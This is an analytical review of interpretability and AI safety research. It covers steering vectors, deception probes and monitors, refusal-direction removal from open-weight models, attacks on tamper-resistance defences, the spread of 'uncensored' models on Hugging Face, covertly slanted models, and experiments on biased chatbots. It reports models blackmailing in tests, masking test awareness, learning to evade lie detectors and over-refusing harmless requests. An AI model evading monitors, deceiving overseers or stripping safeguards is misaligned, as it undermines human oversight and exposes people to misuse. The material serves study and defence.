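Safety testers also use steering to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Some models behave better when they recognise a test, which makes the results hard to trust. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* presents a vector that suppresses this awareness in a model trained to recognise tests. Anthropic used a similar method when it tested Claude Opus 4.6.

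The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026, using a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated summary of the team's post, describes the results. The team built one steering vector from the contrast between a test and real use, and others from unrelated contrasts. One of the unrelated vectors, built from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as the intended vector did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led the model to remark that it was in a test, and it did not blackmail anyone.

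Ivanov quotes Anthropic's report, in which random controls had substantially smaller effects than the most effective vector. The two teams used different models and may have built their controls differently. The model may also have been close to switching between blackmailing and not blackmailing, so that almost any sizeable push could change its choice. That would fit Bigelow and colleagues' account of sudden switches. Ivanov's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under test, but urges caution about safety claims that rest on steering.

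A defensive technique has failed a similar comparison. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. Anthropic had shown that probes built from a few generic questions, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from such questions, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model would not know the trigger.

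Claims of harm need the same check. If a model lies more after researchers add a "dishonesty" vector, they have shown that the model is easy to disturb. To show that the vector represents dishonesty, they also need to show that unrelated vectors of the same size have a smaller effect. It is not enough that adding and subtracting the vector have opposite effects, since this was also true of the bookshelf vector. Kim and colleagues' political essays are stronger evidence than a single yes-or-no choice, because a bookshelf vector seems unlikely to move essays on nine issues consistently to the right.

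If such a check shows that unrelated vectors do as much damage, withholding the "dishonesty" vector protects nobody, and it is more urgent to warn that harmless-looking steering can make a model worse. *SteeringSafety* found such side effects in its tests. If only the intended vector works, it is a more capable tool and a better candidate for restriction.

### Probes and persona vectors as monitors

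Developers can also use probes to monitor a model without changing it. A persona vector monitor measures how far the model's activations lie along the direction for a trait such as sycophancy. A developer can track this measurement during a conversation, or compare it before and after fine-tuning to see whether the training changed the model's character. A deception probe works the same way, using a direction learned from honest and deceptive text.

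One set of deception probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses from Llama 3.3 70B, with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. A probe's usefulness also depends on how common deceptive responses are. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 97 per cent of them raises 97 correct alarms and about 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct.

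A platform could more easily use the probe to test whether a model as a whole lies than to judge single responses. If an altered model deceived its users in 5 per cent of responses, the probe would flag nearly 6 per cent of all its responses, compared with 1 per cent for an ordinary model, and a few hundred responses would be enough to show the difference. This works only if the probe performs as well on the altered model and its users' topics as it did in the laboratory. Like any test for lies, it would also tend to miss edited or slanted models.

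Lie detectors are less reliable outside the laboratory. EleutherAI, a research group, reported from a 2026 lie-detection contest that each of five linear probes gave significantly inverted results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, tending to rate lies as more honest than the truth. Fine-tuned lie detectors also generalise badly. In research Anthropic published in August 2026, they barely beat prompted models in some cases, and larger prompted models often did better than either.

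Even these results are uncertain, because testing a lie detector requires statements known to be lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector* (Smith and Chughtai, 2025) argues that clear examples of strategic deception are hard to obtain. For example, a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green might now believe it, or might repeat the phrase by reflex, instead of lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that existing model organisms (models trained to lie for research) often don't provide known lies, so earlier successes and failures of detectors are hard to interpret. They built 13 replacements and verified from each model's written reasoning that it believed the opposite of what it said.

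Despite these weaknesses, developers are relying more on such tools. The usual way to monitor an AI agent is to have another model read its actions and written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this method effective are weakening. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the same concern as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to concentrate on safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads activations may detect things that don't appear in the text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's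 interpretability team described a similar turn towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Anthropic published one of these translation tools in full. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one model to describe activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. If the rebuilt activations resemble the originals, the description has probably captured something real. The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. They then released the training code and trained versions for popular open-weight models, which gives small platforms and journalists an auditing tool they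 could not easily build. The second model turns words into activations, so it could in principle also help someone construct a steering vector from a written description.

A published detector can also help attackers adapt. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) examined the effects of using a lie detector during training. Models became more honest under certain conditions, including that the detector caught most lies and the training kept the models close to their original behaviour. Under other conditions, they learned to evade the detector. Someone preparing a deceptive model for release could deliberately choose the conditions that lead to evasion.

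## Tests of how easily open models can be altered

An open model running on a private computer lacks the monitoring that a hosting platform can provide, so its only safeguards are those that training has built into its weights. To test how well these safeguards survive tampering, researchers have mainly tried to stop models from refusing harmful requests.

### One direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in its activations that largely controlled refusal. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Deleting the direction made the models refuse far less often and write unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model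 declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses can strain the body.

Editing the weights can make the deletion permanent, with exactly the same effect. People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, but the deletion requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

Instructions in the prompt could still restrain some of the altered models. The altered Llama 2 70B complied with 4.4 per cent of a standard set of 159 harmful requests when given its developer's default instructions, which tell it to avoid harmful content, and 62.9 per cent when run without them. Arditi and colleagues speculate that the change disabled the model's own refusals but not its ability to follow instructions. This offers little protection, because anyone who runs the model can leave the instructions out.

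Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction could do so. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal. These directions differed clearly, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical), yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

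The most recent revision partly restores the original claim. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to control a behaviour reliably. They call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction can both induce and suppress it and further directions add little. They counted only coherent responses as successes. By this standard, refusals from safety training were one-dimensional in both models tested (3 and 8 billion parameters), although several different directions worked about equally well. Even five directions did not reliably control refusals that came from a prompt telling the model to decline everything.

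Having several directions therefore does little to hinder an attacker, who can use any one of them. It may hinder a defender more, because protecting one direction could leave the others open. It is unclear whether honesty and political outlook are each controlled by one direction or by several. In Tam's experiment, slant survived the deletion of a partisan direction, which suggests that political outlook is closer to the second case.

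### Defences built into the weights

Developers protect closed models with filters and monitors. Users of an open-weight model can easily switch these off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out, so a lasting defence has to be built into the model. TAR and SEAM, two prominent attempts at such a defence, are both designed to resist an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples.

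TAR rehearses the attack. During training it simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the weights so that the model would still refuse afterwards. SEAM tries to make the attack backfire by training the model to minimise

cos(g₁, g₂)

where g₁ is the change in the weights that would make harmful answers more likely, and g₂ is the change that would improve ordinary answers. The cosine is 1 if the two changes point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The closer it gets to −1, the more each step towards harmful behaviour damages the model's general ability.

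In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got round both defences, SEAM and TAR, without any fine-tuning. One of their two attacks removed a refusal direction. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the success rate against an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 13 to 85 per cent. The rate rose from 2 to 73 per cent with SEAM and from 5 to 26 per cent with TAR. SEAM penalises harmful training steps, but this attack involves no training.

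Those rates count a request as a success if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. That fairly measures what someone can achieve by trying repeatedly in private, but a person who distributes an altered model has to settle on one variant. When Kuo and colleagues chose a single variant using a separate sample of requests, it succeeded 58 per cent of the time against SEAM and only 6 per cent against TAR, hardly more than with no attack. TAR did worse on a second set of requests, where one variant succeeded 30 per cent of the time. So TAR offered real but uneven protection against alterations that could spread to other users. The researchers also built the attack into the training of a new defence, which can be combined with the older ones and cut success rates by 10 to 20 per cent. Protected models generally followed ordinary instructions less well.

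Defences also tend to look stronger in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. The usual measure is how many steps of harmful fine-tuning a model withstands, where each step adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples, but the best result under outside testing is several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training fails within dozens of steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. Some of the gap between reported and tested results arises because attackers can vary their settings, and a defence that withstands one kind of tampering may fail against another.

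In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) aimed to make such tests comparable. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless text, fine-tuning on harmful examples and changing the model's internal representations. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched over 40 settings and took the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The limit matters because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but give useless answers.

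A second model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Each of the 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. An attacker who tried only one method with one setting would often do less well, but a determined person could easily try 40 settings on a small model. Developers may also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally when they adapt it to a new task, since some of the attacks used only harmless text.

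### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more durable defence is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered text about biological threats out of the initial training data, and the resulting models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. "Unlearning" methods instead try to remove knowledge a model has already acquired, and the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* notes that attackers can reverse them with fewer than 100 examples.

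Filtering training data has limits even for weapons. O'Brien and colleagues' model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper in the prompt. Another team found that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so results may depend on how developers filter. Thousands of training steps may also take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle would then be finding suitable training data, and nobody knows how hard that is.

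Removing text on a whole field of science or engineering from training data seems to give lasting protection, but filtering against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, does not.

### The safeguards of GLM-5.3

Most of these experiments used small models. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that needs data-centre hardware. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards against cyberattacks in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts.

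*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a commentary on the results, explains that the lowest figure came from a prompt alone and the highest from a copy with altered weights, with 50 attempts each. Anthropic made the altered copy using about $4,400 of computing time and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The copy refused 2 to 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90 per cent before the alteration, and did no worse on science questions.

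The techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, two of the three require access that Claude's users do not have, so only the prompt allows a fair comparison of the models' training. The rest of the difference in results comes from keeping Claude's weights private. Vonk adds that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor.

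Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks after the model's launch to finish its safety work. Baptista and Chen reported in a news story that the company had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs the model privately can leave out the screening and monitoring.

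The prompt's success is also relevant to marginal risk. A false explanation of the task's purpose was enough in 32 of 50 attempts, so altering the weights could have gained compliance in at most 18 more. The altered copy is more convenient because it complies without a cover story, but someone who could write a false explanation could already get much of what it offered.

### What the tests leave open about honesty and neutrality

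The safety measures in *TamperBench*, the requests that Kuo and colleagues used, and the figures for GLM-5.3 all concern compliance with harmful requests. None of these results shows whether a tampered model still states what it represents as true or treats opposing political views alike. Compliance is a poor measure of either. Even within *TamperBench*, increases in the main harmfulness score correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases in the other three safety measures.

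Arditi and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence. They gave their models a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, before and after removing refusals. For the largest model in each family, the scores in per cent were:

| Model | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
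| Gemma 7B | 51.7 | 51.8 | 47.1 | 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 | 73.5 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 | 63.1 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 61.8 | 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.4 | 55.0 |

TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, by about 2 points on average, while knowledge changed little in most of them. TruthfulQA measures accuracy rather than honesty, so this small drop does not show that the models had begun to lie.

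Removing a model's refusals can still help someone who wants to mislead others. Llama 3 70B originally refused to write an invented exposé about a president's heroin addiction, but it wrote one after its refusals were removed.

Honesty may be as easy to alter as refusal. Kuo and colleagues observe that fine-tuning attacks often only remove a model's refusals, because the model already has the harmful knowledge. Likewise, a model can already write falsehoods, since it can write fiction and describe other people's errors. Researchers also found that fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice changed how honest it was.

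Removing refusals has worked more reliably than steering models towards dishonesty. This may be because a model usually begins to refuse in the first few words of its answer, so an attacker has to change only one early choice, while a convincing lie often has to hold up over several sentences.

It is also uncertain whether a tampered model still shows internal signs of the change. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. Models may therefore still represent a request as harmful after an attack has made them comply. But in a small Llama model, Kuo and colleagues found that this signal weakened. Harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart before the altered model began to answer, but as it wrote, its activations for many harmful requests came to resemble those for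 harmless ones. The two findings are compatible if the signal fades during the answer. A monitor for lies could face the same problem and would then have to read the activations at the right moment.

Filtering training data, the most durable defence, does not work for honesty. A developer can leave out texts about a pathogen so that the model has little information about it. But a model trained on what vaccines contain can also generate false claims about their contents, and it must be able to recognise false claims to correct them. Similarly, to describe both sides of a political dispute fairly, a model needs information about what each side believes. Honesty and neutrality are also more like the simple tendencies that filtering has failed to control than like a field of science.

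Tamper-resistant training could conceivably protect a model's honesty, but it would obstruct legitimate changes. Users need to update outdated facts, and a model that resists false edits might also resist true ones. Some researchers also want to make models safer by teaching them false information about hazardous procedures, so that they cannot give useful instructions. Neutrality presents a more basic problem, because developers cannot train a model to stay neutral without an agreed way to measure neutrality.

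A test of whether a model stays honest after tampering would be easier to build than a defence against tampering. Researchers could follow the design of *TamperBench*, with a fixed budget for the attacker and a limit on the loss of general ability, and run the honesty benchmark MASK before and after the model is altered. They would also need to test accuracy, to catch edited facts. They should report results for a single altered copy, because a person who uploads a model cannot choose a different variant for each question.

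### Two readings of the same results

These tests lend support to opposite views about publishing. One view is that models are already so easy to alter that a new way to remove refusals adds almost nothing, so withholding another paper achieves little. A cover story already works in nearly two-thirds of attempts, and every model in one benchmark fails under at least one attack.

The same failures can also be seen as a reason for restraint. The *International AI Safety Report* describes safeguards for open-weight models as immature, so they do little to stop each new method. Fine-tuning could already remove refusals before 2024, but research on the refusal direction made this easier, and within two years researchers were using that direction to defeat defences designed against fine-tuning. This history supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to disregard the argument that one more paper adds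 little.

But restraint also makes defence harder. TAR and similar methods train against a narrow range of attacks, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that a wider range might make protection more general. Kuo and colleagues could build their new defence only because they knew the attack. So far, knowing about attacks has helped defenders only modestly, and the benefit goes to future models, not those already in circulation. A short delay in publication is therefore of little use unless a developer is about to release a model and can act on the warning.

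The first view is stronger for refusal, because existing methods already remove it almost completely and a new one could add little. It is weaker for honesty and neutrality, where existing methods of editing and steering are less reliable. A misuser would gain something new from a method that made a large model repeat a falsehood consistently, even under follow-up questions, without obvious damage to the model. The ease of removing refusals would not justify releasing such a method in full.

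## Observation of altered models in circulation

Refusal removal is the best-documented case of an interpretability finding becoming a public tool. By May 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 models altered with a method based on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had reported in June 2024. It had listed about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the broadcaster NPR. Researchers can count these models because their makers usually advertise the change. Nobody has a comparable count of models altered to lie or to take a political side.

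### Counting models without refusals

10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, made the most detailed count. The company, which works on AI security, searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and also went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. The search produced 17,727 repositories, the pages on which people publish a model's files. GPT-5 then sorted them:

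| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Blends of altered models with other models | 547 |
| Malicious training datasets | 178 |
| False hits | 5,367 |

An original altered model is one whose safeguards somebody removed on purpose, using the refusal direction, fine-tuning or some other method. A repackaged copy is the same model in a compressed format that runs on a home computer. There were 2.4 copies for every original, and three accounts had made 52 per cent of them. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but other people's copies of its models remain.

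10a Labs also searched GitHub, a website for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a model without refusals. It classed 411 (25 per cent) as malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or producing content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37 per cent.

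The 25 per cent figure is a share of public software projects, so it is weak evidence of how people use these models. A project that nobody runs counts as much as a popular one, and a fraudster has no reason to publish code. No human checked a sample of GPT-5's classifications, so their error rate is unknown.

### The finding and the packaging

Before November 2025, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of its internals. A free tool released that month reduced the job to one command. Financial Times reporters used it to strip the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

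People published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of people or groups who had made at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. This suggests that making the method easy to use mattered more than the finding. Production had stayed fairly low until then, although anyone could read the method and download its code for 17 months after the 2024 paper. That would fit Shevlane and Dafoe's view that code mainly helps less skilled people.

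The increase has other possible causes, however. 10a Labs attributes 54 per cent of the new models in early 2026 to the tool. If that share held for the whole period after its release, the monthly figures would divide roughly like this:

| Original altered models a month | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Made with the tool | 0 | 183 |
| Made in other ways | 89 | 155 |
| All | 89 | 338 |

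Models made in other ways also increased, by about 74 per cent, probably in part because developers kept releasing new open-weight models that people could alter. Some of the 155 may belong in the row above, because a fifth of all the originals carried no sign of how their makers had altered them. But some of the tool's users would have used an older method without it, so the tool did not necessarily add all 183.

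The first month is better evidence than the averages, because the supply of models to alter changes little in so short a time. In October 2025 nobody had published a model made with the tool. In November people published 132, which was 55.5 per cent of that month's total. About 106 were made in other ways, slightly above the earlier average, so most of the 132 were probably additional. But this is only one month, and there is no control group. Monthly counts of other fine-tuned models on Hugging Face would help show how much uploading grew in general.

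Growth in applications, by contrast, sped up in mid-2025, before the tool existed. Developers published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration coincided with improvements to a separate service that installs a ready-made model with one command. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention that service, while 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty per cent of the applications use one family of models, whose creator made the first version by fine-tuning and released it in 2023, a year before the refusal-direction paper. Much of the visible use of models without refusals therefore has little to do with interpretability.

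Packaging seems to explain most of the growth in the number and use of altered models. This supports stricter norms for code and finished models than for findings. But Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the tool, was not one of the paper's authors. If the researchers had kept their code private, he or another programmer could still have written a version from the paper's description. A norm among researchers could have delayed such a tool, but it could not have bound him.

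### The tool developer and the researcher

Weidmann called the safeguards censorship. He said in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine". He told NPR that criminals' use of AI models follows from models being tools, and objected that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable. His main argument was that existing power structures will become permanent if powerful people have unrestricted models and nobody else does.

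Weidmann also maintained that most of the demand came from legitimate research. Neither he nor his critics could show who the users were, because people run these models on their own computers. WYSU describes the evidence of misuse as anecdotal. In one example, a user of a cybercrime forum recommended the tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Weidmann told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had made more than 3,500 models with the tool and downloaded them 13 million times. The figures are his own, and one person may download many models or the same model repeatedly.

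Andy Arditi, first author of the 2024 paper, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article, reports that Arditi wants a middle way between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions. He suggests studying how users could customise a model without removing all of its safeguards.

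In 2024 he and his coauthors judged that their method made it slightly easier to get round safeguards but did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models. That marginal-risk argument was reasonable at the time, because fine-tuning was already an alternative. They considered what a skilled person could do with the paper but did not anticipate a tool that needed no skill. The later figures don't prove the judgement wrong, because they are counts of models and not measures of harm. But they show that an assessment of marginal risk needs to cover the tools other people are likely to build from a paper.

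Other people have turned refusal removal into a business. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026) covers one company's product launch in October 2026. 10a Labs reports that another company commissioned an altered model from a well-known maker of such models, and that other people then published 73 repackaged copies.

### What platforms remove

Hugging Face's rules depend on what a model is for. They prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy* in ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. Hugging Face may remove content and suspend accounts. The text dates from April 2025 and was still in force in October 2026.

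A model that answers every request will write malicious code if asked, but its maker may not have designed it for that. Hugging Face has not explained how it decides which of these models to remove. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks, but in November Stokel-Walker found others openly advertised for the same purpose, as well as unrestricted models from the same uploader. The company did not answer his questions about the difference.

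Hugging Face treated deepfake tools similarly. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that the company removed some tools for making sexual images of real women after journalists exposed them, but left many others online.

GitHub bans material that directly supports attacks in progress, but it told the Financial Times that it allows source code that could help someone develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security on balance. According to the news site AI-Radar, Meta sent the tool's project a legal notice about altered versions of Llama in May 2026, and the project deleted them from every repository it controlled. It could not delete copies in other people's repositories.

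Alice, the security firm that tested altered models with the Financial Times, did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub before sharing its results with the newspaper. Notifying them after a model's release would have achieved little, since Weidmann said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, makes the best case for stricter hosting rules. He says that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from making the altered models available to everyone. A few accounts make most of the copies, so a platform could reduce the supply by acting against those accounts. This would also cut off legitimate users, including security researchers, for whom Woodward thinks the models are useful.

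### Models altered to lie or take sides

PoisonGPT is the clearest case of an interpretability tool being used to plant a falsehood in a public model. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security used the knowledge-editing technique ROME to alter GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. Mithril uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under an account name one letter short of "EleutherAI", the group that made the original, and then published an account of what it had done.

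PoisonGPT was a demonstration, and Mithril had a commercial reason to dramatise the danger because it was developing a product to certify where models came from. Mithril reported that the edit changed the model's accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language by only 0.1 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because questions about toxic language would not reveal a false fact about the Moon. The upload was more instructive, because it showed that a plausible name was enough to mislead a careless user without any weakness in the model.

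Perplexity, an AI search company, openly altered a model's politics. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 fine-tuned to answer questions censored in China. Experts identified about 300 censored topics for the company, which then collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity reported that the new model no longer avoided these topics and reasoned as well as the original.

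Whether R1 1776 is neutral depends on the measure. Answering a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre instead of evading it makes a model more informative by almost any standard. A question about Taiwan's legal status is harder, because readers in Beijing and Washington would disagree about what a balanced answer contains. The model's name does not suggest neutrality, since it refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

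*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The full-precision model resisted censorship, but a compressed copy still gave some refusals that matched Chinese government positions. Compression can therefore unintentionally change a model's political behaviour. Thousands of the altered models on Hugging Face are compressed copies, and 10a Labs did not test how they answer political questions.

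Refusal removal also has political uses. In 2024 the developer Leonard Lin applied it to Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so that the model would discuss topics it had declined. This used an interpretability finding, but it only stops the model from refusing, and the model's answer may still repeat the official position it learned in training.

### Slant from the developers themselves

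The slanted models that have reached the most people came from their own developers. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed to ignore sources accusing Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, it praised Hitler after an update that included instructions not to fear offending politically correct people. xAI apologised and said the update had been active for 16 hours.

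xAI attributed each incident at least partly to instructions. People noticed the incidents quickly because the output was crude or the instructions were easy to extract. A small shift in tone on a few topics would have attracted far less attention.

Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested for comparison. The center ran downloaded weights on its own computers, so the slant could not have come from a filter on DeepSeek's website. An American agency chose the narratives, and a test of American government narratives might rank the models differently.

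| Case | How the slant or falsehood got in or out | Interpretability tool? | Openly announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | A knowledge edit added a false fact | Yes | Only afterwards |
| R1 1776 | Fine-tuning removed censorship | No | Yes |
| Lin's version of Qwen2 | Refusal removal opened censored topics | Yes | Yes |
| Grok | Instructions, by xAI's account | No known use | No |
| DeepSeek | Probably training | No known use | No |

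The most consequential of these cases did not require interpretability research. This is consistent with the laboratory comparisons in which prompting and fine-tuning worked at least as well as steering. But crude methods may also be easier to detect, so these cases do not show that nobody has used steering or editing covertly.

### Covert alterations

10a Labs found altered models by searching for words such as "uncensored", which people who remove a model's refusals use to help users find it. A propagandist would give a politically biased model an ordinary name and describe it as a faster or smaller version of a popular one, so the search would miss such models however many existed.

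Scanning model files can uncover some covert tampering. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five that concealed malicious software and had 2,428 downloads in total. This shows that people use shared models to deceive those who download them, although the scan found very few cases. The same kind of scan would not find a falsehood planted by editing a model's weights, because an edited weight is one number among billions and lacks the recognisable form of malicious software.

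Comparing a suspect model with its original is more promising, but most differences have innocent causes. Fine-tuning changes many weights, and compression rounds nearly all of them. An auditor who knew the compression settings could compress the original in the same way and compare the results. This would work for a model released as a compressed copy with no other changes, but it would not reveal alterations that a developer had hidden in a genuine fine-tune.

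The remaining method is to question the models, but a small survey would leave much uncertainty. If auditors tested 1,000 randomly chosen repositories with a perfect test and found no covert alteration, the true share could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence), or nearly 10,000 repositories. Testing the most downloaded models first would make better use of the effort, because a slanted model with more users can mislead more people. Auditors would need to ask both factual and political questions, in several languages, and put the same questions to the original model, since it may already have a slant.

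## Experiments on people who use biased or false models

Experiments on people suggest how a covertly slanted model would affect its users. The researchers mostly slanted their chatbots with written instructions, not with steering or editing. Since users see only the text, the results should carry over to any altered model that writes equally well.

### Undisclosed slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then decided. Democrats who had the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised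 veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who had the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

The other task concerned obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The biased versions also often moved opinions toward their own bias on these topics. But on topics that liberals tend to support, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already moved people from both parties in a liberal direction. The neutral version had refused to take a stance on 76 per cent of the Political Compass questions, so a model can look neutral on a questionnaire and still shift its users' opinions.

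When Fisher and colleagues asked, 54 per cent of the people with a biased version said it was probably or definitely biased. They had shifted about as much as those who did not notice the bias, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. The versions used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different things; the conservative one, for example, talked more about security. The researchers measured only immediate effects.

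*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied models that nobody had deliberately slanted. Of the 935 registered US voters in the study, 695 discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, over five exchanges. The other 240 wrote down their own thoughts. All three models favoured Biden, although the researchers had not told them to persuade anyone.

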